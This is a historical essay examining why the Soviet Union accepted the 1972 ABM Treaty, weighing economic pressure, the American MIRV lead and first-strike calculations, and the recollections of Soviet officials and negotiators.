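The best figures for Soviet spending on missile defense are also American, and they are rough. McNamara estimated that the Moscow system cost at least $15 million for each interceptor on its launcher, including a share of the radars. At that price, the 64 launchers the Soviet Union finished would have cost about $1 billion. The $20 billion to $25 billion he gave for a full Soviet system would have bought about 1,300 to 1,700 such launchers, far fewer than the number of American warheads he expected. His total was a guess, because he did not know what kind of system the Soviet Union would build.

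Estimates of the whole Soviet military budget also differ. Morriss (1990) collects several in *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987*. The CIA estimated that the Soviet military took about 12 percent of national output between 1967 and 1977, and that military spending grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in the 1970s, about as fast as the economy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that spending rose from 30 billion rubles in 1965 to 42 billion in 1970 and 48 billion in 1979, or only about 1.5 percent a year after 1970. Official Soviet figures for defense and science combined fell between 1970 and 1975.

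As a rough estimate, a missile defense costing $20 billion to $25 billion would have cost between 18 billion and 22.5 billion rubles at the official rate of 0.9 rubles to the dollar. Over ten years, that is about 2 billion rubles a year, or about 5 percent of the Stockholm institute's figure for 1970. If costs doubled, as McNamara expected they might for Nike-X, the share would be about 10 percent. This would have been a serious burden, but the Soviet government had just raised military spending by 40 percent in five years. It could have paid for one large missile defense, particularly if it had cut other spending. Replacing that defense every decade while American missiles multiplied would have been much harder.

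The economy was growing more slowly than Soviet leaders had hoped, and Morriss describes its domestic problems as already severe by 1971. But some of the best-known signs of trouble came after Brezhnev signed the treaty, including the poor harvests Morriss lists in 1972, 1975 and 1979. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation at later arms talks, writes of an "economically ruinous race" in missile defense. The phrase is poor evidence about 1972 because he is describing American proposals of 1989–91, when the Soviet economy was in far worse condition.

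### Refusing to build is not the same as wanting a treaty

Soviet leaders understood that missile defense was expensive well before they agreed to limit it. In February 1967, Premier Kosygin discussed it in London with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and his foreign secretary. *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (Weiss, 1967), a set of notes that the American official Seymour Weiss took from the British record, reports that Kosygin called such systems "very costly" and said any child knew it was easier to buy offensive weapons. He still rejected the American case for limits, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible. The notes are secondhand, but Kosygin was arguing against limits and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the expense.

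A country that thinks missile defense is a waste of money needs a treaty only to stop the other side from building one. If the United States had built a defense, the same cost-exchange ratio would have favored the Soviet Union as the attacker. By McNamara's estimates, if Moscow thought that threatening 22 to 44 million American deaths was enough, it could have offset the 25-city system for about $2.5 billion to $10 billion and the 50-city system for about $5 billion to $19 billion.

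Those sums give Moscow some financial reason to want a treaty, since an agreement would spare it the extra missiles. The reason is strongest at the upper end of the range, where offsetting an American system would have cost about as much as building one. But the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly anyway, and some of them would have helped offset an American system. An explanation based on cost has to assume that Soviet leaders either wanted to avoid the extra expense or doubted their missiles would get through. That doubt would depend on how good they expected American technology to be, as well as on what they could afford.

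### What happened to the money

In London, Kosygin had also predicted that if the two sides curtailed missile defense, they would spend the money saved on offensive weapons. Later figures broadly support his prediction. In a table that Morriss reproduces, the Soviet Union had about 450 submarine-launched missiles in 1972 and 950 in 1980, and its strategic warheads rose from 2,100 to 6,000 over the same years. Its land-based missiles stayed at around 1,400 to 1,600 because the 1972 interim agreement limited new launchers. By the CIA's figures, the military's share of the economy did not fall.

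Moscow also kept spending on missile-defense development, and by Aldridge and Maust's estimate it was spending far more than the United States by 1980. The treaty may still have saved money, because without it the Soviet Union might have paid for interceptors as well as the extra warheads. The Stockholm institute's figures also show military spending growing more slowly in the 1970s. But in the CIA's figures, much of the slowdown came before the treaty, with growth falling from 15 percent in 1968 to 6 percent in 1969 and 1.1 percent in 1970.

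Morriss makes the best case for taking the economic motive seriously. His thesis compares six possible reasons for Russian and Soviet arms-control policy from 1899 to 1987, including military parity, domestic politics and rivalry with China. He finds that pressure to move resources into the civilian economy was the most persistent reason to negotiate in earnest. Tsar Nicholas II called for a peace conference in 1898 partly because Russia could not afford to match its neighbors' weapons. In 1960, Khrushchev said that troop cuts would save 16 to 17 billion rubles a year. Brezhnev told the Communist Party congress in March 1971 that success in the arms talks would "free substantial resources for constructive purposes."

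For the Brezhnev years, however, Morriss considers economics a contributing cause, not the deciding one. He argues that the Soviet Union had to reach rough military equality with the United States before it would sign. He also thinks better relations with the West, which brought trade and technology, relieved the economy more than the arms limits did. In December 1971, *Pravda* reported contracts worth $125 million with American firms. His evidence comes largely from Western scholarship and public speeches, and the speeches about peace and prosperity were also propaganda. Still, Soviet leaders probably wanted to spend less on weapons if they could do so safely.

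Economic pressure that lasted for most of a century cannot by itself explain why Moscow agreed to limits in 1972. Kosygin opposed limiting missile defense in 1967 even though he knew it was expensive. The economic explanation would be stronger if the burden had become much heavier between then and 1971, when Brezhnev praised the talks. That may have happened in 1968, when military spending rose 15 percent, but by 1970 spending had almost stopped growing.

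## How did American multiple-warhead missiles change the calculation?

Between 1967, when Kosygin resisted limits on missile defense, and 1972, when Brezhnev accepted them, the United States tested and deployed multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) and the Soviet Union did not. A single American submarine armed with MIRVs could overwhelm Moscow's missile defense system. MIRVs also raised the possibility that an American first strike would destroy so many Soviet missiles on the ground that even a thin American defense could stop most of the rest. That possibility gave Moscow a better reason to fear an American defense than the cost of matching it. But the 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs, so an explanation based on MIRVs must also account for why Moscow accepted agreements that left them unrestricted.

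### The American lead

President Lyndon Johnson authorized the American MIRV program in January 1965, and the first flight test came on 16 August 1968. Kieninger (2016) writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles by June 1969, with 21 more planned over the following year, and finished testing in the summer of 1970. The first Minuteman III squadron became operational in North Dakota on 29 December 1970, according to *Minuteman Missile Nuclear Warheads*.

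| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRV flight tests | 1968 | 1973 |
| First land-based MIRVs deployed | 1970 | 1974 or 1975 |
| First submarine-based MIRVs deployed | 1971 | 1978 |

The deployment dates come from *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American program, except that Kieninger puts the first Soviet land-based MIRVs in 1974 instead of 1975.

Poseidon, the new submarine missile, carried about ten warheads, while Minuteman III carried at most three. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took his office's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) to the Moscow summit as talking points. His staff expected MIRVs to raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100. That implies that about 550 of its 1,000 missiles would be Minuteman IIIs. *The Origin of MIRV* gives a figure of more than 5,000 warheads for the submarines.

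The Soviet Union was adding missiles instead. It had about 1,000 ICBMs when SALT began and about 1,500 when it ended, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Some carried several warheads, but these fell in a group and could not be aimed at separate targets. In 1969, American officials argued over whether tests of the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, showed something more advanced. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that Nixon told the press its warheads had landed in a pattern matching the layout of American silos, while his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, said the Soviet Union could not yet launch MIRVs. In May 1972, Kissinger's staff still believed it had none.

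Historians disagree about how far Soviet missile defense caused the American program. Kieninger writes that construction around Moscow triggered it. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who told the Senate that planners first wanted MIRVs in 1961–62 because they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, and only later saw their use against defenses. Laird also denied that MIRVs were a response to the Moscow system. Both motives probably mattered. McNamara supported MIRVs partly to show that missile defense was futile and partly to resist the military's requests for more missiles. Because American planners also wanted the extra warheads for their targets, Moscow could not count on stopping the program by giving up its interceptors.

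### One submarine against the Moscow system

A Poseidon submarine carried 16 missiles. At ten warheads each, it could launch 160 warheads against the 64 interceptors around Moscow. If every interceptor destroyed one warhead, 96 would still get through. If only half of the interceptors worked, 128 would. If the missiles had carried one warhead each, the defenders could have fired four interceptors at each warhead. With each interceptor having a 50 percent chance of success, an average of one warhead would have got through.

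The example assumes that the United States would aim all of one submarine's warheads at a single city and space them so that one nuclear explosion could not destroy several. Neither was difficult. The American fleet had 41 missile submarines, though not all carried Poseidon. Raising the defense to the treaty's limit of 100 interceptors would have left at least 60 warheads unintercepted.

Decoys could also have exhausted the Moscow system, but American engineers came to prefer real warheads. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the change to the mid-1960s and to an influential 1965 Pentagon study called Pen-X. Decoys and chaff were bulky and could triple the weight of a missile's payload. Releasing them accurately also took a maneuvering final stage, which was most of what a MIRV system needed anyway. One participant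 described an extra warhead as "almost like putting a weapon inside of a decoy", since a defender could ignore a decoy it recognized but had to fire at a warhead.

Saturation explains why the Soviet Union stopped enlarging the Moscow system, but not why Soviet leaders would want to limit an American one, since they too could have planned to saturate it. The important change behind that goal was that MIRVs might destroy Soviet missiles before launch.

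### A first strike followed by a thin defense

Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,500 single-warhead missiles in silos and accurate American MIRVs destroy 90 percent of them. The remaining 150 must then get past 672 interceptors, the number planned for the thin Sentinel defense. Suppose also that each interceptor works half the time and that the defenders spread their shots evenly.

| | Full Soviet attack | Retaliation after an American first strike |
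|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads | 1,500 | 150 |
| Interceptors per warhead | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Warheads that get through | 1,164 | About 7 |
| Warheads that get through if each travels with nine convincing decoys | About 1,470 | About 116 |

The same defense stops less than a quarter of the full attack and about 95 percent of the retaliation. Seven warheads would still be a catastrophe for the cities they hit, but they would cause far less destruction than either side thought it had to threaten.

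The result depends heavily on the nine-tenths, which in turn depends on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *r*, its chance of success is

P = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²).

In *The Origin of MIRV*'s calculation, a 50-kiloton warhead with a CEP of an eighth of a mile has about a 62 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 300 pounds of pressure per square inch. This implies that *r* is about 0.15 miles. Because *r* grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, it would be roughly 0.23 miles for one of Minuteman III's warheads, at about 200 kilotons. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put American accuracy at a quarter of a mile. At that accuracy, one warhead has about a 46 percent chance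 of destroying a silo, and destroying nine silos in ten takes four warheads per silo. An attack on 1,500 silos would therefore take 6,000 warheads, while the Minuteman III force was to carry about 1,650.

The United States therefore could not have carried out the first half of the example in 1972, at least with Minuteman. But the formula squares the ratio of distance to accuracy, so halving the CEP has the same effect as using four times as many warheads. With a CEP of an eighth of a mile, one warhead per silo would be enough, or 1,650 in all. (Both figures assume that every missile works and that one explosion does not disrupt the next warhead.) Soviet planners judging in 1970 what threat they would face in 1980 could not sensibly assume that American guidance would stop improving. Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, wrote in a 1970 memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, that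 they "must assume continuing improvements in US accuracies".

The other assumptions mostly favor the attacker.

- The example leaves out submarines. If 100 more warheads survived at sea, the defenders would face 250, and about 41 would get through instead of seven.
- It assumes that all 672 interceptors could reach any warhead, which the short-range Sprints among them could not.
- It assumes that the defense's few radars survive.
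- It assumes that the Soviet missiles are still in their silos when the American warheads arrive.

According to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT*, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, complained at the talks on 27 April 1970 that supporters of multiple warheads ignored submarines and reasoned as if fixed land-based launchers were the only weapons. He added that early-warning systems might allow the Soviet Union to launch its missiles before the attack arrived, so that American warheads would hit empty silos. When Gerard Smith, who headed the American delegation and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked whether Moscow really meant to launch on the reading of instruments that could be wrong, Semenov did not say that it did.

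His remark fits badly with a decision Moscow had made nine months earlier. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) describes a Soviet commission of scientists, officers and industry representatives that worked for more than a year, apparently around 1968. It recommended that the Soviet Union harden its silos and plan to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Defense Council, which decided military policy, confirmed the choice in July 1969. A country that intends to absorb an attack has to care how many of its missiles survive, so Semenov was probably making a debating point about the empty silos. The decision also shows that Soviet leaders had a remedy other than a treaty, because hardening a silo reduces *r*, which lowers each warhead's chance of destroying it.

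### Why this is the best case for fear

Soviet leaders could have feared even a mediocre American defense if American missiles also became accurate. They did not need to believe that the United States could protect its cities from a full attack. The United States was ahead in both technologies, and their combination explains why a government with 1,500 missiles might worry about a few hundred interceptors.

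The vulnerability of Soviet silos also answers the objection that Moscow could have overcome an American defense cheaply by building more missiles. That objection assumes that adding missiles costs less than defending against them, and McNamara based his cost estimates of the Soviet response on mobile missiles, which are hard to find and strike. If the Soviet Union added missiles in silos and only one in ten survived an attack, it would have to buy ten for each one it could count on, raising the cost of offsetting the defense tenfold. Mobile missiles and submarines would avoid the problem, but the Soviet Union had put most of its money into silos.

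American officials judged their own forces by the same test. Spiers, a State Department official, wrote that the main criterion was the number of American warheads that would survive a first strike and penetrate Soviet defenses. He expected the Soviet Union to be able to field up to 2,100 interceptors by the end of the 1970s, compared with 879 in the full Safeguard system, and he wanted low limits on both sides. He worried about his country's ability to retaliate even though it was ahead in MIRVs, so Soviet planners had more reason to worry about theirs.

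### The agreements left MIRVs alone

The 1972 agreements limited neither MIRVs nor the number of warheads, as the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office notes in its history. Kissinger's staff used this to argue for the agreements in Washington, writing in their notes that the United States was stopping part of the Soviet programs "while we continue our own programs."

By itself, this is not a serious problem for the explanation. The combined threat requires both a first strike and a defense that can intercept the surviving missiles, so removing the defense is enough to defeat it. Under the treaty's limits, 150 surviving Soviet missiles could have reached almost any American city unopposed. But a government afraid of a first strike should also have wanted to protect its silos, and a limit on MIRVs would have done that directly. The lack of such a limit is even stranger if, as the Soviet diplomat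 Roland Timerbaev recalled in a statement quoted by Nazarkin, Moscow originally wanted the talks to deal with offensive weapons because the United States had a huge advantage in them, while the Soviet Union was making progress in missile defense.

### The proposals of 1970

The best time to ban MIRVs was before either side had finished testing them. In 1969, Smith proposed freezing both sides' strategic weapons where they were, which would have ruled out MIRVs and further missile defenses. Nixon did not let him offer this to the Soviet delegation. Neither side raised MIRVs when the exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November.

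In March 1970, Nixon asked for four options for the next round of arms talks, in Vienna. *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970), published by the Office of the Historian, lists them, and only one would have banned multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). The American delegation nevertheless proposed a MIRV ban in April, and the Soviet delegation replied with its own.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
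|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side proposed to give up only the MIRV work it could spare. The United States had nearly finished testing, so under its own proposal it could have built MIRVs and stored them, while the Soviet Union could not have developed any. Spiers had already written in March that the United States could forgo further tests and still deploy with confidence, and that the Soviet side might therefore refuse a ban that prevented it from catching up. Under the Soviet proposal, Soviet engineers could have kept testing until they had a working system, and the United States would have had no way to check whether Soviet factories were making the warheads.

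Kieninger argues that the White House wanted Moscow to refuse a ban. Congress was pressing for one, so Nixon and Kissinger offered it with inspections that they knew Moscow would reject. But at a June 1969 meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon wanted to raise inspections and said that "if you give it away get something for it". That sounds more like bargaining than sabotage, though he never traded the demand away.

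The United States may not have needed inspectors to verify a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, either. Satellites and radars could monitor flight tests, and an advisory committee chaired by John McCloy, a veteran American official, told Nixon that intelligence would be enough. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, concludes that the administration's real concern was its freedom of action. The Pentagon had a more serious objection. The State Department thought Soviet multiple-warhead tests were still at an early enough stage for a ban to be practical, and the Pentagon disagreed.

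### Did Moscow want MIRVs of its own?

Much of the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union signed because it feared losing a missile-defense race. The Defense Council's July 1969 decision set the direction for a new generation of missiles, including the R-36M, a heavy missile that later carried multiple warheads. In April 1970, the month the Vienna talks began, engineers near Moscow test-fired the main element of the R-36M's engines for the first time, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M missile*. A smaller missile from the same generation, the MR-UR-100, first flew in 1972. Later in 1970, Moscow proposed an agreement that covered only missile defense, which would have let all this work continue, as the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* points out.

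Moscow also had a lot to gain by waiting. The SS-9 could carry about seven times as much as Minuteman, so the Soviet Union could eventually put many more warheads on each missile. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted in 1969 that 400 SS-9s might carry 3,200 accurate warheads by 1978. MIRVs would have helped the Soviet Union retaliate, too. If the 150 surviving missiles in the example had carried eight warheads each, about 860 of the 1,200 warheads would have gotten past the American defense.

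None of this proves that Moscow would have refused a fair ban. The United States never proposed halting MIRV tests without also requiring inspections, and Nixon kept Smith from exploring Soviet views in 1969, when the Americans had run only a few tests. Late that year most American observers still thought Moscow wanted a complete ban on missile defense, which would have led logically to a ban on MIRVs. Kieninger argues that by the summer of 1970 Moscow would no longer accept a ban on tests alone, because it would have kept the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs of its own. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, later recalled the American argument that Moscow would not agree to give up MIRVs "when we had tested and they hadn't." The argument suited officials who wanted to keep MIRVs, but by mid-1970 it was probably true.

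Being behind the United States may have made Moscow want limits on missile defense, but it made Moscow reject any limit on MIRVs that would have preserved the American lead. This difference makes sense if Soviet leaders expected to catch up in MIRVs but doubted that they could catch up in missile defense, or that it was worth trying.

Soviet leaders' later behavior suggests that they expected to catch up in MIRVs. One option that Kissinger gave Nixon in the spring of 1973, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1973), would have left the Soviet Union with no land-based MIRVs while the United States kept its own. When Kissinger proposed a ban on testing Soviet land-based MIRVs that May, Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward." Soviet MIRV tests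 began that summer. In November 1974, as the first Soviet MIRVs were entering service, Brezhnev agreed with President Gerald Ford in Vladivostok that each side could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.

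## What do Soviet documents and participants say about the motive?

Soviet participants left fairly good evidence that technical advisers in Moscow doubted missile defense well before 1972, but much thinner evidence that Soviet leaders signed the treaty because they expected to lose a race. The strongest evidence for that motive is one diplomat's claim that a scientist talked Brezhnev out of competing with the United States. Another diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, recalled that Moscow had been making progress in missile defense when the talks began. Most of this testimony dates from the 1990s or later, when Brezhnev and the most important advisers were dead.

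### The 1967 commission

In 1967, a Defense Ministry commission reviewed the Moscow system and decided against completing it as its chief designer, Grigory Kisunko, had planned, partly because it could not cope with MIRVs. Only a test version was ready then, at the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan. Kisunko's plan called for eight long-range radars, but the builders continued with only the two they had already started. The commission's members and the text of its report remain obscure, so the account of its reasons comes from later historians.

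Even so, the decision is useful evidence because it shows that, five years before the treaty, Soviet experts expected American missiles to beat Soviet interceptors. American engineers did not flight-test MIRVs until August 1968, so the commission was looking ahead to a weapon that nobody had flown, unless the historians used the term loosely for any missile with several warheads. The commission's known reasons do not address whether American interceptors could stop Soviet missiles. Fear of that would have given Moscow a reason to want a treaty rather than just a smaller program.

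The decision did not end Soviet work on missile defense. In *Воспоминания об истории КБ системного программирования*, a memoir of one of the program's design bureaus, V.N. Moiseenko recalls that the Ministry of Radio Industry created a new organization, Vympel, to take charge of the work in January 1970, two months after SALT opened. Vladimir Markov, a deputy minister, ran Vympel, and Kisunko became his deputy for science. The government may have been trying to rescue a failing program, or it may have wanted to keep the technology alive whatever happened at the talks.

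Because Kisunko worked under a ministry official, his admirers also have a reason to blame officials for what went wrong. *Исповедь Главного конструктора*, Boris Malashevich's interview with General Nikolai Ostapenko, another of the program's creators, is dedicated to Kisunko's memory. In it, Malashevich warns that published histories of the program contradict one another. Podvig points out in his article on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that nobody knows how a defense would perform in a nuclear attack, so its builders can claim almost anything for it. People who want more offensive missiles can just as easily exaggerate the other side's defense. It is therefore hard to refute either a designer who remembers that his system would have worked or a missile engineer who remembers that it was hopeless.

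### What Keldysh told Brezhnev

Georgy Kornienko, who later became first deputy foreign minister, comes closest to answering the question directly in *Through the Eyes of a Marshal and a Diplomat* (1992), a memoir he wrote with Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a thesis by a former American officer who interviewed Soviet officials after the Cold War, includes the relevant passage. Hines reports that Kornienko gave Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, almost sole credit for stopping plans to compete with the United States in large-scale missile defense. According to Kornienko, Keldysh did it through his influence on Brezhnev and on Dmitri Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of the arms industry. Even in 1970–72, Kornienko wrote, Brezhnev "accepted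 as truth whatever Keldysh said."

Keldysh certainly had access, because he sat on the Politburo commission that handled arms control. Ustinov chaired it, and its members also included Defense Minister Andrei Grechko, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, the KGB chief Yuri Andropov and Leonid Smirnov, who headed the government's Military-Industrial Commission. Brezhnev was not a member, and Hines thinks Keldysh in effect represented him. Kornienko also had no obvious reason to invent the story, since it credits a scientist, not the Foreign Ministry. But he was angry about Brezhnev's incompetence, and that may have shaped his story of a leader who understands nothing and repeats what his adviser tells him.

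The timing also fits poorly with the claim that Keldysh stopped a large program. The government had canceled the Aurora project for a national missile defense in 1967, and work on the Moscow system had slowed by 1968. If Keldysh did stop a large program, he either did so before 1970 or blocked a new expansion that left little evidence.

Hines's summary does not give Keldysh's reasons. Keldysh might have thought that the United States would win, that the cost was too high, or that missile defense was futile for both sides. Hines describes him as considering nuclear arms racing "wasteful, self-destructive, and unrealistic," which is consistent with all three reasons.

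Igor Illarionov, an aide to Ustinov, described a meeting above Yalta in July 1969, where Brezhnev gathered 50 or 60 ministers, generals, designers and academicians to choose between two new missiles. Grechko preferred the one with six warheads, while Ustinov and Keldysh preferred the one with four, which had better protection against attack. Keldysh said the country could not hope to destroy the enemy in a single blow and should use its technology to guarantee retaliation, the only way to deter an American first strike. Brezhnev was upset that his advisers had not settled the matter beforehand, and he approved both missiles. Keldysh and Ustinov then wrote the decision, which Illarionov called "practically a military doctrine for the country." When an official brought the papers to Grechko's country house for his signature, the defense minister left by the back door and stayed away for several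 hours.

Illarionov's account of the meeting suggests why Keldysh might have opposed a large ABM system even if he did not expect the Soviet Union to lose a race, although it does not mention missile defense. If the country's safety depends on retaliation, money is better spent on missiles that survive an attack than on interceptors that cannot stop one. The same reasoning would have made him care about an American defense, which could weaken Soviet retaliation, but no witness quotes him on this.

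Grechko's position complicates the fear-of-losing explanation. Hines says he generally opposed arms-control measures, and guesses that this was because no agreement would give him enough of an advantage to offset American technological superiority. If that guess is right, a belief in American superiority could lead a Soviet leader to reject a treaty as easily as to want one.

### Interviews with officers and planners

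*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) draws on interviews that Hines first collected for a study commissioned by the Pentagon. The records are uneven. Some are transcripts of tapes, others come from notes, and a few are summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterward. Many of the Soviet witnesses disliked tape recorders, and in 1989–90 several were not convinced that the Cold War was over. The interviewers sometimes made provocative statements to get the witnesses talking. They tried to question each man alone, so that colleagues would not influence him, and interviewed the best-informed witnesses several times over three or four years.

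The interviews show a strong Soviet sense of inferiority. Illarionov said that "we were always behind the U.S." in developing nuclear missiles. General Andrian Danilevich, who joined the General Staff in 1964, said that Soviet planners had once expected to survive a nuclear war because their country was larger and its industry less concentrated. By the 1970s, he said, they had decided that "there was no chance in hell that we would survive."

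Brezhnev seems to have personally feared nuclear war. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, retell a general's recollection of a 1972 command exercise. The briefers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When the officers asked Brezhnev to press a button, he trembled and asked Grechko whether it was definitely only an exercise. This fear gave him a reason to sign agreements with the United States, but it was different from expecting to lose a competition in radars and interceptors.

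Some evidence that the Soviets feared American defenses comes from A.S. Kalashnikov, who tested missiles and nuclear weapons and served on the Defense Ministry's military-technical committee. He called communications the Soviet Union's "Achilles' Heel" in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He calculated that after an all-out American strike, the country could have launched only 2 percent of its missiles, because orders would not have reached most of the surviving silos. Two Soviet research institutes estimated 6 and 10 percent. Kalashnikov also compared the two countries' command systems in a report for the General Staff. He counted eight fully protected American command centers and no Soviet ones, and said the report had a devastating effect.

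These percentages make a thin American defense look much more dangerous. The table shows their effect in the earlier example, where 1,500 single-warhead missiles face Sentinel's 672 interceptors and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead.

| Estimate of missiles the Soviet Union could launch | Missiles launched | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (Kalashnikov) | 30 | Practically none |
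| 6 percent (missile industry's institute) | 90 | Fewer than one on average |
| 10 percent (Strategic Rocket Forces' institute) | 150 | About 7 |

Danilevich said that planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. On the most optimistic of the three estimates, the Soviet Union barely reached that level if the United States had no defense, and any working interceptors would have pushed the Soviet Union below it.

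But no witness makes this argument, and it combines estimates that may come from different years, since Kalashnikov did not date his calculation. He proposed better communications and two spherical command posts inside mountains, not a treaty. He also thought that destroying warheads in flight was "impossible for either us or for the Americans." If other Soviet experts shared that view, they had little reason to fear Safeguard, even with only a weak force left to retaliate. The National Security Archive also says that the Soviet side was not interested in using its right under the treaty to defend a missile field. That is odd for a government worried about its silos, although it had no suitable short-range interceptor and had already chosen to harden the silos instead.

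Soviet leaders may also have received a distorted picture of American strength. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defense-industry department, said that officials always skewed intelligence for the leadership toward the largest possible threat. Sergei Blagovolin, a military economist, remembered working on one such estimate in about 1971, which concluded that the United States could build 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within a few months of mobilizing. Officials who believed that would have believed in a rapid expansion of Safeguard too. But Blagovolin recalled that the government used the estimate to justify building more weapons. Exaggerating American capacity served the arms industry, which wanted orders, and would not obviously have made the industry favor a treaty that limited those orders.

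Hines argues that the defense industry was the most powerful group in Soviet defense policy under Brezhnev. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned Hines's study, was not fully persuaded. The treaty restricted an arms program, so if the industry usually got its way, either missile defense had weak support within it or someone had an unusually strong reason to overrule it.

### Timerbaev and the case for Soviet confidence

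Timerbaev's recollection, in a passage that Nazarkin reproduces, is evidence against a Soviet fear of losing the race. He says that Moscow first wanted to limit offensive weapons because it was "making progress in mastering missile defense technology" and trailed the United States in offense. The two sides did not agree to concentrate on a missile-defense treaty until May 1971.

This fits the situation in 1969, when the Soviet Union had missile-defense launchers around Moscow and the United States had none, but the Americans led in MIRVs. Soviet work on missile defense was continuing, and Vympel was about to take it over. A government in that position could reasonably prefer to limit offensive weapons even if it had no fears about missile defense.

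Timerbaev may not have known how poor the 1967 commission thought the Moscow system was. CNA (2024), an American research organization, notes that the Russian military's influence on arms-control decisions depends partly on its ability to monopolize relevant information. Soviet secrecy was at least as strict, so a diplomat could have heard about the successful interceptions but not the flaws. Timerbaev also introduces his explanation by calling the Soviet position "quite understandable," which sounds more like an inference than a memory of what somebody told him.

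If Timerbaev is right about 1969, the Soviet side did not come to the talks already convinced that it was losing in missile defense. But his account does not explain the treaty, because by the end of 1970 Moscow was proposing an agreement limited to missile defense. If it had first wanted to restrict offensive weapons, where the United States led, the change could mean that it now considered American defenses the greater danger. It could also mean that Moscow felt safer about offensive weapons, with about 1,500 ICBMs by the end of the talks and its own MIRVs on the way.

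Agreed Statement D, one of the clarifications attached to the treaty, is another sign that some people in Moscow still had hopes for advanced defenses. It deals with systems based on "other physical principles," such as lasers. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* connects the statement with a Soviet laser project that later failed, and adds that the project's head had relatives at the top of the Soviet leadership. Those family ties could explain why the project was protected even if neither Brezhnev nor Ustinov expected it to work. But Soviet leaders would have had less reason to care about keeping that option open if they had been sure they would lose every future contest in missile defense.

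### The negotiators' memoirs

Anatoly Dobrynin was the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the period. Nazarkin quotes a passage from Dobrynin's memoir, *In Confidence* (1995), that describes William Foster's lunchtime proposal of January 1964. The passage shows that Dobrynin heard the argument about cost eight years before the treaty, but not whether anyone in Moscow accepted it.

Nazarkin writes that Moscow at first rejected the American idea because it considered defense moral and offense immoral, but that "in the long run, American reasons reached Soviet leaders." In his Russian memoir, *Об СНВ. Об Африке. О жизни. Воспоминания дипломата* (Nazarkin, 2024), he writes that the first contacts on strategic weapons came soon after the Cuban missile crisis and under its influence, and that Foster repeated his ideas that summer. In this account, persuasion and the shock of nearly going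 to war changed Soviet leaders' minds, and American superiority in radars played no special part. But Nazarkin did not lead strategic-arms talks until 1989, and his account of the 1960s depends on other people's memories.

Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov were better placed. Their book *The Big Five* (1995) describes how the Soviet Union made arms-control decisions and is named after the Politburo commission on which Keldysh sat. The publisher's description on AbeBooks dates the commission to 1969, while Hines puts it in the early 1970s. The same description says that both men took part in the process from 1969 to 1991 and that they trace the main changes in Soviet positions, starting with SALT I. According to another description on AbeBooks, Detinov, an army general, helped create the system for preparing decisions and took part in its daily work. He is therefore a strong witness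 to what the ministries proposed and when they changed their minds, but he was further from the private conversations in which Keldysh may have influenced Brezhnev.

Two later experiences could also have affected how Detinov remembered the choice of 1972. From 1989 to 1991 he opposed an American missile defense as the military expert in the group that argued with the Americans about defense and space weapons. By the time the book came out, he was taking part in a joint Russian-American program on missile defense.

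### Memory after Reagan's announcement

All of these witnesses gave their accounts after March 1983, when Reagan announced the program that became SDI. For the rest of the decade, Soviet officials defended the ABM Treaty against that program. Nazarkin remembers visiting American laboratories in 1989 and repeating "in a robotic fashion" that the treaty as signed in 1972 was "our icon." Someone who had spent years using the treaty to hold back American technology might easily come to believe that this had always been its purpose.

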